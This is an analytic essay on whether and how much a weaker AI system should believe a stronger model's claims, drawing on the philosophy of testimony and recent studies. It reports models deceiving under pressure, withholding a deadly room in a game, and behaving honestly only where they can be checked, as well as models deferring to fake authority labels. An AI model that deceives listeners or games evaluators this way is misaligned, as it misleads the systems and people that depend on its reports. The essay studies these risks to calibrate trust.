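# How Much Should a Weaker AI System Trust the Testimony of a Stronger One?

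## What does it mean for a weaker AI system to take a stronger one's word?

AI systems now get some of their information from other AI systems, and the two often differ in ability. A cheap model that is stuck on a task asks a more expensive one for advice, as in Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026). A small model grades a larger model's answer to a question the small model could not have answered. In a team of models of mixed strength, one makes a claim that the others cannot check. In each case, the weaker system receives a claim from a system that probably knows more than it does, and must decide what to believe.

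People have long faced a version of this problem, since most of what anyone knows about history, science or yesterday's news comes from others. Philosophers who study the epistemology of testimony ask when it is reasonable to believe what others say, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI systems.

### The basic terms

The *source* is the stronger system, which makes a claim, and the *receiver* is the weaker one, which hears it and must decide what to believe. *Testimony* is a claim offered as true, which the receiver could believe because the source said it. Philosophers disagree about how much more the word requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* attributes a similarly loose definition to Elizabeth Fricker, who puts no restriction on the subject matter or on how well placed the speaker is to know about it.

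*Deference* means becoming more confident in a claim because a source made it. A receiver that comes to agree with a claim by working through a proof has not deferred. Deference can be partial, as when a receiver goes from 30% to 40% confidence on a source's say-so, or complete, as when it adopts the source's answer outright.

Counting how often a model changes its answer is a poor way to measure this, because the count combines models that drop something they knew with models that have no answer of their own and go along with someone who sounds sure. A receiver is usually in the second position. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) separates the two cases by whether the model could solve the puzzle unaided. When someone pressed an answer on them, models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they solved reliably (11 of 310) and in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could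 not solve (114 of 321).

*Reliability* is the probability that the source's statements on a given kind of question are true. *Sincerity* is whether the source says what its own processing supports rather than what serves another aim.

### Stronger at what?

Which of two AI systems is stronger depends on the task. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) compares two language models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R-large, at judging the logical relationship between sentences in fifteen African languages. XLM-R-large was 14.5 percentage points more accurate on Amharic, and mDeBERTa was 22 points more accurate on Igbo. One model was more accurate on eight of the languages and the other on seven. A system that always passed hard cases to the bigger model would have lowered accuracy in about half the languages.

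Even within one task, a model can do better than another on some cases and worse on others. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), BERT, a small specialised model, beat a general language model at classifying one set of clinical texts, scoring 0.911 to the general model's 0.765 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score still improved when BERT passed the cases it was likely to get wrong to the general model, which caught hedged language that BERT tended to miss.

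Philosophers who write about epistemic authority, a standing that makes someone's word worth taking, have reached a similar view. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adopts Christoph Jäger's definition, which makes authority relative to a particular person, domain, time and goal. So "the source is stronger" is best read as shorthand for "the source is currently better placed than this receiver to find the answer to this kind of question."

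### Finding the truth and telling it

A source that is better able to find the truth may still not report it honestly. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately. They took a model's belief to be the answer it gives without pressure, provided that its answers to related questions agree, and counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Across 27 models of the time, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for use by the Dutch government, found a weak tendency for more factual models to be more honest, but GPT-5 ranked first on factuality and last on honesty.

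*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable result in newer models without pressing them to lie. Four models choose among four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth more to a model that does not have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room" where a model loses a point. Only one model learns which room that is. It withheld this from the others or actively misled them in 73% of runs. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did so in every run and the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 in 59%, while GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of its family, did so in only 6%. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, because the game rewards deceit and marks the information as secret. But they are evidence against the hope that more capable models will also be more sincere.

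Strength does not make a source insincere either. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models in a standard economics game, in which an adviser knows the true value of some quantity but wants the listener to act on a different one. By default, the models announced the true value plus their own bias. Such a message is literally false, but a receiver that knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true value exactly, so how useful a message is depends partly on what the receiver knows about the source.

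A little arithmetic shows how ability and sincerity combine. Take a yes-or-no question. Let *c* be the chance that the source's own processing reaches the right answer, and *s* the chance that it reports that answer and not the opposite. If its lies fall at random, its reliability is

*r* = *s* · *c* + (1 − *s*) · (1 − *c*),

where the last term covers lies that happen to come out true. A very able source with *c* = 0.95 that lies a fifth of the time has a reliability of 0.77. A less able one with *c* = 0.80 that never lies has 0.80, and is the better one to believe. Real lies would probably not fall at random, since a source with an aim of its own would lie where lying pays. That is why the definition of reliability speaks of a given kind of question: a good average can hide a bad patch exactly where the stakes are high.

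### Claims, arguments and instructions

Suppose a small coding model asks a larger one why a test keeps failing. The larger model replies: "The server's clock is in the wrong time zone. Print the timestamp and you will see that it is two hours off. Change line 40." The first sentence is a claim to believe, the second is an argument to check, and the third is an instruction to follow. Useful messages usually mix these (the advice in Anthropic's scheme can be a plan, a correction or a signal to stop), and the receiver should treat each differently.

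Only the claim's weight depends on who makes it. An argument can be judged by its steps, and printing the timestamp gives the same result whoever suggested it. But this holds only as far as the receiver can follow the argument. Ten pages of reasoning that it cannot check amount to a claim that the reasoning is sound. A receiver that reasons for longer can also check more for itself. When two of the models in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* reasoned for as long as the settings allowed, they could work out the puzzles without taking anyone's word, and they adopted the answer pressed on them in none of 548 and none of 648 conversations.

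AI developers have written rules about who may give a model orders. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command", which assigns each instruction a level of authority and resolves conflicts between instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) ties authority to a party's role in the conversation. A model that directs other models acts as their operator or user and may instruct them. It treats whatever they send back, including any commands, as information. Authority doesn't depend on ability, so a weak model can direct a strong one, and a strong model consulted as a tool has no right to give orders.

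Such an entitlement is not evidence of truth. Evidence for a claim is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, and a party's rank is the same in both cases. An operator's right to have the report in French doesn't help the operator know whether the server's clock is wrong. However, an instruction is good evidence of what the person giving it wants. And if somebody assigned ranks by past accuracy, rank will correlate with truth, but then the evidence is the record of accuracy.

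Believing a system is easy to confuse with obeying it, partly because people use the word "trust" for both. Anthropic writes of giving operators more trust than users, which is about whose instructions count, and also of trusting the output of a well-established programming tool, which is about reliability. Because of this confusion, a model might correctly ignore a document's request to override its orders but still believe the document's false account of the facts, as Kumar and Chopra (2026) describe in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. Obedience can also be mistaken for belief. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that describing a partner's credentials had almost no effect on a model (a 6% asymmetry, compatible with chance). Telling the model that it was the junior trainee and should give the senior expert's judgment significant weight had a larger effect. A model that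 defers because of that instruction is obeying whoever wrote the prompt, and it would defer just as much to an incompetent partner with the same title.

### In what sense a model believes

A language model can be said to believe things in a functional sense. Given a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and so indirectly to each possible answer to a question. It then acts on those probabilities by answering, calling a tool or editing a file. Believing an answer to degree 0.8, in this sense, is assigning it a probability of 0.8 and behaving accordingly. Norms of trust concern what probability a system should give to an answer after hearing a source, so they apply to anything that assigns probabilities and acts on them, whether or not it has any understanding or experience.

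Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers and actions are consistent enough for this to be useful. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. Each case came with sixteen different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They inferred a single number for each case, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time.

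Weaker models did worse, which matters because the receiver is the weaker party. A bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability of illness exceeds one third. An instruction to act above one third should lead to the same choices, and so should a rule that a missed illness is twice as bad as a false alarm. The strongest models treated all three nearly alike, while weaker ones often required a higher probability before acting when the choice came as a bet. Smolin and Wilder still think that degrees of belief describe weaker models usefully, but such a model may not act on the probability it states.

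They also found that a model's beliefs depend only partly on its training. In the two models they examined for this, about half of the variation in the probabilities reported for one case came from the reasoning text already in the model's context. A source's message becomes part of that context, so it can change what the receiver believes without retraining.

### Always deferring and never deferring

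The simplest policy would be to believe whatever the stronger system says. Suppose the receiver gets 60% of some class of yes-or-no questions right, the source gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. The source is then right and the receiver wrong on 36% of questions, and the reverse is true on 6%, so always deferring raises the receiver's accuracy from 60% to 90%. But the policy does not adjust if the source becomes less reliable. If the questions shift to a topic where the source is weak, or the source acquires a reason to lie, the receiver's accuracy falls with the source's.

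Current models come uncomfortably close to this policy when a claim is labeled as endorsed by an authority. Kumar and Chopra added a note to trivia questions saying that an unnamed "verified source" endorsed a particular wrong answer, without giving a reason. With the note, seven of eight models got wrong between 45% and 88% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) varied the supposed endorser's rank, for instance from high school student to professor. Higher-ranking endorsers helped models more when they were right and hurt them more when they were wrong. Models also became more confident in the errors that high-ranking endorsers led them into. The label might deserve that weight if it reliably marked better answers, but in these experiments anybody could have typed it.

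A weaker system that never defers to a stronger one is safe from its lies but loses useful help. Anthropic reports that its small model Haiku scored 19.7% on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, and 41.2% when it could consult the larger Opus. Not all of that gain comes from deference, since Haiku could presumably test some of the advice itself. But a system that gave no weight to the stronger one's word would have to check every suggestion from scratch, and often it could not.

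The game with the death room shows the harm in trusting too much and in trusting too little. Because 73% of informed models deceived the others, believing everything would be foolish. But of the 237 uninformed models that received an honest warning, 44% of those that voiced doubts about it entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. This is a correlation, and the doubters may have differed in other ways. A change to the rules gives firmer evidence. Casey and colleagues told all the players that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying who. The share of honest runs in which at least one player entered the death room then fell from 88% to 1 in 229. Players now had a reason to think that a warning might come from someone who knew.

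Under either simple policy, the receiver can't act on such a reason, because its response is fixed before it has learned anything about the source. To do better, the receiver has to work out what would justify trusting a source and how much trust that justification supports.

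## Is a stronger model's output testimony at all?

Suppose a stronger model sends a weaker one the message "The server's clock is in the wrong time zone." Under the loose definition, this is testimony, but many philosophers also require that the speaker intend to communicate, and some require that the speaker take responsibility for what they say. If the stronger model does neither, its output is more like an instrument reading, and it is unclear how much of the philosophy of trusting speakers applies.

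### Vouching for a claim

On assurance views, a speaker gives a hearer a reason to believe a claim by vouching for it. *Getting told and being believed* (Moran, 2005) distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. On Moran's account, if someone tells you that the road is closed, her words give you a reason to believe it because she takes responsibility for their truth. Ordinary evidence works differently, since a footprint shows that somebody passed whether or not anybody meant to leave it.

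Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, treats telling as an invitation to trust. If a woman tells a man that it is noon when he evidently needs the time, he slights her if he doesn't regard her words as any reason to believe it. He could ignore her without slighting her if he had only overheard her telling someone else. If he accepts the invitation and somebody later challenges his belief, he can demand a reason from her, and she is at fault if she has none. Hinchman defines sincerely telling a hearer that *p* as follows: the speaker intends her assertion of *p* to give the hearer an initial entitlement to believe *p* through his recognition of that intention, and he does recognise it.

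A language model would have trouble meeting this definition. It would need to intend that the listener understand its intention in a certain way, and there would be little point in reproaching it for a false claim. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis from Virginia Tech, presumes that current systems lack such mental states but concedes that philosophers dispute this. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) adds that a model trained on text inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of a testifier, because it takes on no responsibility for what it produces. The paper also predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than it preserves who made a claim and what counted against it, both of which a receiver would want to know.

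Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a model's answer can look just like a human judgment even though the process behind it isn't judgment. This is a good reason not to infer much from fluency. A person usually needs some knowledge to give a detailed, well-organised answer, but a model can produce one with or without it. Still, a process that isn't judgment may get things right, so the answer shouldn't be ignored for that reason alone.

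Even if the assurance views are entirely correct, the receiver is in the position of Hinchman's eavesdropper, who has no claim on the speaker but can still learn the time by overhearing a woman with a watch say that it is noon. Without the assurance, the receiver lacks one kind of reason to believe what was said but still has the evidence.

That evidence is weaker when a source talks about itself. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) criticizes people for treating AI systems as informants on factual questions, rather than as instruments like thermometers, but dismissing whatever the same systems say about their inner states. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, gives a reason to treat the two differently. A self-report is evidence only if its words refer to the state in question and that state causes the report. Šekrst traced models' statements about their own minds through training and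 found that even the trained models' reports vary with the framing of the question and show no dependence on the model's state. Receivers often get more modest self-reports, such as "I am 90% sure" or "I ran the test," and these could be better evidence. A developer can measure whether a source is right more often when it reports more confidence. If it is, its confidence reports depend on something relevant.

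### Output as an instrument reading

If the output has no speaker behind it, the weaker system could treat it like a thermometer reading. The philosopher Ernest Sosa has argued that knowledge from instruments and knowledge from testimony are both justified by reliability. On that view, it hardly matters whether the output is testimony. Others insist on a difference. Goldberg, discussing Hinchman and Moran, takes up the idea that testimony is a speaker's guarantee of truth, which a thermometer cannot give. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, counts Goldberg among the philosophers who hold that we can trust only agents who can take responsibility for what they do. Scientists now depend on AI systems that are not such agents and whose workings nobody fully understands, and Koskinen concludes that the usual account of trust in science cannot accommodate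 them.

*Of Opaque Oracles* answers this question using the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It argues that researchers need evidence that AlphaFold2 is reliable for the task and need to trust the people who tested it, but they don't need to trust the system itself in any rich sense. This seems right for AlphaFold2, because a laboratory can work out a protein's shape by other means and compare. It is less reassuring for a language model that answers open-ended questions, because many of its answers can't be checked independently.

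A model is also an unusual instrument. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, notes that traditional instruments apply a fixed function grounded in physics, while learned ones acquire their function from data, which upsets the usual assumptions about measurement and uncertainty. A thermometer's maker can explain why mercury rises with heat, and so why it will keep doing so, whereas a language model's maker mostly has a record of how well it answered past questions. The philosopher of science Duede holds that our justification for believing deep learning is reliable can't be reduced to the kind we have for instruments or the kind we have for experts.

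### The source as a kind of expert

Human experts are opaque too. A patient could follow a doctor's reasoning fully only after something like the doctor's own training, yet it is reasonable for the patient to defer. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, builds on this. From the philosopher John Hardwig, Ross takes three minimal conditions for deferring to an expert: the layperson has not done the reasoning, could not do it, and cannot judge the expert's evidence. For opaque AI they become:

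- neither humans nor transparent models have done the task on the scale intended;
- transparent models are not practically capable of doing it;
- nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available.

Ross thinks the move from people to machines is legitimate because trust in experts rests on what expertise is, and on institutions that certify experts and can revoke their certification, rather than on faith in experts' goodness.

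Bell's thesis is about when we can reason as if an AI were a testifier. It draws on Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who asked when one thing is a good model for another. In Hesse's account, the two must share observable features, those features must produce the property of interest in the model, and there must be no known essential difference between the two. Bell relaxes this slightly. The features may also support a norm, such as "one ought to defer here", and a difference counts against the analogy only if it would interfere with the conclusion. For example, someone choosing between two human experts looks at their track records, whether other experts agree, and signs of bias. These matter because they bear on who is likely to be right, and they would matter for the same reason if both experts were machines. So one can reason this way without asserting that the AI has intentions.

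Bell prefers this to inventing new concepts. The philosopher Ori Freiman, for instance, has defined "AI-testimony" partly by requiring that no human be directly involved in producing it. Bell imagines a student who has several models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in. The professor sees that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Freiman's definition may wrongly exclude this case because a human picked the essay.

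Bell works through one of the pitfalls of modelling. Carried over word for word, Hardwig's first condition would allow deference whenever nobody has done the task, even if doing it would take a moment. The human case shows that this would excuse laziness, and Ross's mention of scale helps to repair the condition. It needs a further repair for a weaker AI receiver, because whether the receiver "could not" do the reasoning depends on how much computation it may use, as with the models that could solve puzzles once they reasoned for long enough. The condition should be that the receiver cannot do the reasoning with an acceptable amount of computation.

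A larger gap is that all of Hardwig's conditions describe the layperson, so a receiver can satisfy every one of them even when the source knows nothing. Certification has to fill this gap, but Ross admits that AI has a short record to certify. Ross suggests, among other things, counting passes through the training data in place of the years over which human experts prove themselves. That looks weak, since another pass over the same data adds no outside scrutiny. Checking whether models with different designs and training data agree is more promising, provided that their errors are independent.

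Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, criticizes analogies between experts and AI systems in general, and denies that shared opacity makes both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. In an earlier talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau called it unscrupulous to present AI systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses". Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that the same thing may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

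Boisseau is right that opacity explains why a layperson has to rely on someone but doesn't show that this someone is reliable. But Ross's case also relies on certification, so much of it survives this objection. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) raise a different objection in *Experts or Authorities?*, that genuine expertise requires understanding, which they think AI systems cannot have. Perhaps "expert" is then the wrong word, but a receiver that only needs to determine whether the clock is wrong doesn't need that label.

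DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that a language model can be a credible expert under the right conditions, but not a credible ordinary testifier. In trying to explain this tension, DuVall considers the motives of the companies that own the models. The comparison between a model and a thermometer fails because of these motives.

### Why calibration is not enough

A thermometer cannot lie, because its reading depends on the temperature and its own condition, not on who is looking at it. To use one well, you check it against known temperatures, correct for any error, and repeat the check occasionally in case it drifts.

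Some insincere sources are no harder to use than a thermometer that reads two degrees high. The models that reported the true value plus their own bias were like this. A source is harder to use when its distortion depends on the listener. A language model's output depends on its whole prompt, which may show who is asking, what they hope to hear and whether they could catch a mistake.

Suppose a source is right 95% of the time on questions where the receiver can obviously check the answer, and 70% of the time elsewhere, because it has some other aim that it pursues when nobody can tell. The receiver can measure the source's reliability only on questions it can check. It tries 200 of them, finds about 190 correct answers, and concludes that the source is 95% reliable. But on the questions where the receiver needs help, the source is right only 70% of the time. Trying 2,000 questions would make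 the receiver more confident in the 95% figure without revealing the error.

If a source adapts its words to its listener, we need to check its aims as well as its accuracy. One could ask it the same question while varying who seems to be asking, or what they seem to want, and see whether the answer changes even though the facts haven't. The concern applies even to a source without intentions in the philosophical sense, if its answers depend on the listener in a way that serves some end other than accuracy.

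Bell's version of the analogy gives sincerity too little weight. Bell lists it among the human properties with no counterpart in AI, and says such differences don't affect the choice between two sources. The analogy does include bias, but its counterpart to an expert's interests is a gap in the training data. Ren and colleagues, however, measured a functional counterpart to sincerity, and it can determine which of two equally able sources is better to believe. Bell's own method of changing the human model until it fits can correct the analogy. For many AI sources, the right model is a knowledgeable adviser who may have a stake in what you do.

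A source can be right to adapt to its listener. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) borrows two requirements from the philosophy of testimony, without attributing beliefs or intentions to the models. They are competence and audience-orientation, which means responding to the situation and needs of those who depend on the source. A source should explain a bug differently to a weak model than to a strong one, but it shouldn't change the diagnosis to please the listener. A test that only checked whether the wording changed would not distinguish between these two kinds of adaptation.

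### When the listener is also a machine

Almost all of this work assumes a human hearer, and some of it doesn't apply when the hearer is a small model. Haiku slights nobody if it discounts a suggestion from Opus, and it cannot usefully resent a wrong suggestion or demand an apology for it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* argues that a language model is neither a normal speaker nor a normal hearer, meaning one who trusts under the standing norms of a community. Between two such systems, there may be no invitation to trust and no one to accept it.

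A person who expects to be blamed for a false statement has a reason to check it before speaking, so her willingness to vouch for it is some evidence that it is true. A machine receiving another model's output would lack this evidence, though training could produce a similar effect if false claims reliably reduced the model's reward. Whether training has done so is a question of reliability, to be judged from that model's record.

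To set a probability, the receiver still needs to know how reliable the source is on this kind of question, whether it is sincere, and whether there are defeaters, which are reasons that remove the justification a claim would otherwise give. Hinchman's example with the time illustrates two kinds. The man may have seen the woman bang her watch against a lamp-post, in which case he doubts that it is noon without doubting her. Or he may mistrust the woman herself. A receiver is in the first situation if it learns that the source's search tool has been returning last year's pages, and it should discount the claims that relied on the tool. If it learns that the source earned reward whenever others agreed with it, it has grounds to doubt much more of what the source says.

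### Who answers for the claim

Someone may still be accountable for a model's output. The philosopher Philip Nickel has suggested treating artificial speech as a kind of proxy speech, where a machine produces the words, and law or convention makes someone else responsible for them. The developers are the obvious candidates, just as an airline is responsible for what its announcements tell passengers, even when they are recorded. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* allows for something similar, since review and correction can begin once a person or institution starts using a model's output.

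This reply does better at explaining who is to blame for a false output than at explaining why anyone should believe the output. Nobody at the developer has considered whether this particular server's clock is wrong, so nobody there is vouching for that claim. The developer can vouch for a rate, for example that the model correctly diagnoses faults of this kind nine times in ten under stated conditions, much as a manufacturer vouches for a thermometer's accuracy. Liability makes such a promise more credible, because a company that will pay for a false one has a reason to test first. But the company also wants to sell the model, so its promise is itself testimony from an interested party, and an outside evaluator's figure would deserve more trust.

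A receiver can use such a guarantee only if it knows which model it is dealing with and whether the tests covered this kind of question. When a message has passed through several systems, the receiver may know neither.

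## Does the weaker system need reasons to trust before it believes?

You ask a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane. You have no particular evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, uses this exchange to distinguish two views. *Reductionists* think you should suspend belief until you have independent evidence that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about. *Anti-reductionists* think you may believe her without such evidence, provided you have no reason to doubt her. A small model that gets a message from a model it knows nothing about is in much the same position as you are.

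### Trust that rests on experience

David Hume gives the classic reductionist account in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. He argued that we believe witnesses because we have found that their reports usually prove true, not because reason alone reveals any connection between what people say and what is true. Experience has also taught us that reports usually match the facts because people have fairly good memories, are inclined to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught lying. Hume thought that if we had not learned this about people, we would put no confidence in testimony.

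Under global reductionism, a hearer needs evidence that people mostly tell the truth, and none of that evidence may itself come from testimony. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, thought that hardly anyone could meet this standard. If you check Alice's word against Bill's, you then have to check Bill's against Carly's, and you either return to Alice or never stop. You can't rely on your own observation either, because nobody has time to confirm more than a small part of what they have heard about history, medicine or biology.

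The problem looks even worse for a language model. Most of its information about the world came from text that others wrote, so when it checks a claim, it usually checks it against more text. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that young children may have a way out. A child who hears someone mention a cat can often see the cat, and can see that the speaker sees it too. From many such cases the child could conclude that people tend to talk about things they are in a position to know. A model that learned only from text has never seen a cat alongside a sentence about one. Some models get a little evidence of this kind, for instance when a coding model reads in a manual what a command does, runs it and receives the result. But that is evidence about manuals, and it gives little support for trusting testimony about a subject like the causes of the First World War.

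Even if a receiver could establish that most human writing is true, it wouldn't know much about a stronger model, whose output isn't human writing. Fricker (1994) argues in *Against Gullibility* that testimony is too mixed for a single accuracy rate to be informative. The rate for a particular kind of speaker on a particular kind of subject is more useful.

### Evidence about this speaker, on this occasion

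Fricker agrees that global reduction is hopeless and denies that it matters. The argument she wants to stop runs as follows. We do gain knowledge from testimony. We can't independently confirm that speakers are trustworthy. So we must have a right to trust them without confirmation. She rejects the claim about confirmation, because a hearer doesn't have to vindicate testimony in general. She only needs evidence that this speaker is trustworthy in making this statement, which takes two things:

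- the statement is sincere;
- the speaker is competent on the matter, meaning that if she sincerely asserted this on this occasion, it would be true.

Under local reductionism, a good general reputation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a speaker on a particular matter. Someone who is wrong about most things probably still knows what she had for breakfast, and a careful person may be unreliable about something she is emotionally involved in.

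The Stanford Encyclopedia describes reductionism as requiring that the hearer's reasons for trusting a speaker not ultimately rest on testimony. Read strictly, this would exclude any language model, since even its grasp of what an error rate is came from text. Fricker requires only that the evidence not come from the speaker in question. The hearer may use everything else she knows, even though she relied heavily on testimony to learn it, so a model can meet Fricker's requirement.

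In one respect, a weaker system can get reasons to trust its source more easily than a person can. A developer can test the source on 1,000 faults with known causes. If it diagnoses 930 correctly, its reliability on faults like these is 93%, give or take about 1.6 percentage points. A person can't test a stranger this way. The developer can then store the figure where the weaker system will find it. The weaker system has to take the developer's word for the number, but the developer isn't the source, so this avoids the circularity that worried Fricker.

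Checking can still be circular, however, because developers often train small models on text that larger models produced. If the receiver learned from the source, then checking the source's claims against the receiver's beliefs partly compares the source with itself, and any error the two share will look like confirmation. The known answers used for checking therefore have to come from somewhere other than the source.

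Fricker thinks the best evidence for whether to believe a speaker is an explanation of why they said this now. Their track record comes second, and where the two conflict, the explanation should take priority. When a reliable friend reports seeing flying saucers, you wonder whether she is joking, has been tricked, or really saw them. You can weigh these explanations because you know a lot about people.

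An AI receiver should probably reverse this ranking. Its ideas about speakers come mostly from human writing and may be false of another model. Until we have a good theory of why models give the answers they do, a record of how often those answers were right is a better basis for trust.

Monitoring poses a similar difficulty. Fricker expects hearers to stay alert, often unconsciously, for signs of untrustworthiness in a speaker's tone and manner. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, objects that research on lie detection shows this to be no more reliable than trusting blindly. Other researchers dispute this reading of the evidence, but a system that receives only text has even fewer of these signs to go on than the people in those studies. It would do better to monitor things that a source can't shape by choosing its words, such as the log of which tools the source ran.

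### Trust as the starting point

Thomas Reid, in *The Philosophy of Reid*, held that trust comes before experience. He observed that children believe everything they are told until they meet with deceit, and experience then makes them more careful. If we learned to trust by reasoning from experience, children would believe nobody and trust would grow with age. Reid concluded that we have two natural tendencies that fit each other. The *principle of veracity* is a tendency to speak the truth, which takes no effort, so even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. The *principle of credulity* is a tendency to believe what others tell us. Without it, he thought, most people could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what they hear.

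The argument from children shows that trust comes first, but not that it's justified. To justify trust, Reid needs speakers' tendency to tell the truth to match hearers' tendency to believe them. If speakers didn't tend to tell the truth, hearers' tendency to believe them would just be a weakness.

Language models probably lack the speaker's half, a tendency to tell the truth. They first learn to continue text, including novels, propaganda and honest mistakes, and a false continuation is no harder to produce than a true one. Later training rewards answers that a person or another model rates highly. This favours the truth only as far as the rater can recognise it, and beyond that point it may favour answers that please or persuade. Something like a tendency to tell the truth might still emerge. The models that Ren and colleagues caught lying did so under pressure, which is close to Reid's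 picture, in which people lie only when something tempts them. But a receiver that can often guess what would tempt a person may have no idea what would tempt a model. And when different companies train the source and the receiver, nothing guarantees that the receiver's trust will match the source's truthfulness.

The hearer's half also raises the question of whether a weak model is more like a child or an adult. Local reductionism seems to imply that three-year-olds can't justifiably believe their parents, since they have seen too little to have good reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fricker has answered elsewhere that adults need reasons but young children don't. A model in the first stage of training resembles the child, because it has nothing yet to check its reading against. Once deployed, it has a body of knowledge and perhaps some tools, so its position is closer to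 the adult's.

Tyler Burge's paper "Content Preservation" (1993) defends default trust without relying on human nature. His Acceptance Principle, which Goldman quotes, entitles a person to accept whatever is intelligible to her and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. As Graham reconstructs the argument, an intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source, because expressions with content presuppose a system of beliefs and intentions that uses reasons. Reason aims at truth, so a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth. The hearer has this entitlement even if she doesn't know the grounds for it and couldn't state them.

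Fluent prose was strong evidence of a rational mind while only people could write it. Now a small model that can barely reason about servers can produce an intelligible sentence about a server's clock. A defender of Burge might reply that the people who wrote the training text were rational and some of their rationality survives in the output, or that the strongest models plainly do reason, since they solve hard problems step by step. These replies seem fair about ability, but they don't establish sincerity. A rational source with an aim of its own may lie when lying serves that aim, and its rationality will make it better at lying. Graham grants the Acceptance Principle for the sake of argument and still thinks Burge has not shown that it rests on the nature of reason. People's assertions may be reliable only because of contingent facts about human social life, in which case somebody has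 to check whether models' assertions are reliable too.

Many people already follow Burge's principle with AI. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who accepts a chatbot's unsourced claim because she knows of nothing against it is an anti-reductionist. Citations may do little to change this, since the paper also mentions an experiment in which citations increased people's trust even when they were picked at random.

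### What was the receiver's trust selected for?

Default trust can also rest on facts about the hearer. In Burge's wider theory, as Graham explains it, capacities for forming beliefs have the function of forming true ones. A hearer is entitled to a belief if the capacity behind it is working normally and is reliable in *normal conditions*, roughly the conditions that explain how the capacity came to be as it is. Present conditions needn't be normal, so if you unknowingly wander into a town of habitual liars, you are still entitled to believe the people you meet until something gives them away. In Graham's own proper-function account, a way of forming beliefs has the function of being reliable if its past reliability helps to explain why it has persisted.

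Language models tend to go along with the text they are given, partly because they are trained to predict text. If a meeting is on Tuesday on page one of a document, it will usually still be on Tuesday on page ten, whether or not there was ever a meeting. Training on human ratings may then strengthen the tendency because people like agreement. Neither kind of training gives the model's trust the function of finding the truth.

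A developer could give the small model a better history by training it on problems with checkable answers, supplying an adviser that is sometimes wrong, and rewarding only correct answers. If the model comes to rely on the adviser where doing so leads to correct answers, the truth of the adviser's testimony has helped shape the model's trust. On Graham's account, the model could then have the kind of entitlement you have when you believe the stranger from Spokane.

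But if the adviser in training was honest and the one in use isn't, the receiver is still entitled to believe what it's told as long as it notices nothing wrong. That is a reasonable way to judge the receiver's conduct, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to deploy it. For that, you want to know how often the receiver will be right in the conditions it will meet.

### Asking something of both sides

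Jennifer Lackey has cases that challenge both default trust and local reductionism. In one of them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells, you see aliens from another planet drop a notebook that seems to be in English and to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to believe or doubt the report, and believing it would be irrational, which is a problem for anyone who defends default trust. Local reductionists have trouble with the case of a tourist who asks a passer-by for directions and hears that the hotel is three blocks down the road. The tourist seems justified in believing this, though she knows almost nothing about the passer-by.

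Lackey's own view, dualism, requires that the speaker actually be reliable and that the hearer have some reasons of her own, though only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational.

This division of labour is attractive for AI because a small model can't properly evaluate a large one, but a developer or an outside tester can. The small model then needs only modest grounds for trust, such as finding the source on a list of tested models. However, the receiver can't tell for itself whether the speaker's condition holds, so dualism seems more useful to someone assessing the receiver than to the receiver itself.

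DuVall argues against treating language models as ordinary testifiers, because a belief based merely on a model's say-so is unjustified under reductionism, anti-reductionism and dualism. The argument is right as a warning against automatic trust, but it seems too strong when applied to every language model, at least under dualism, because actual reliability varies with the model and the kind of question, and people can measure it.

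### Defeaters a model could recognise

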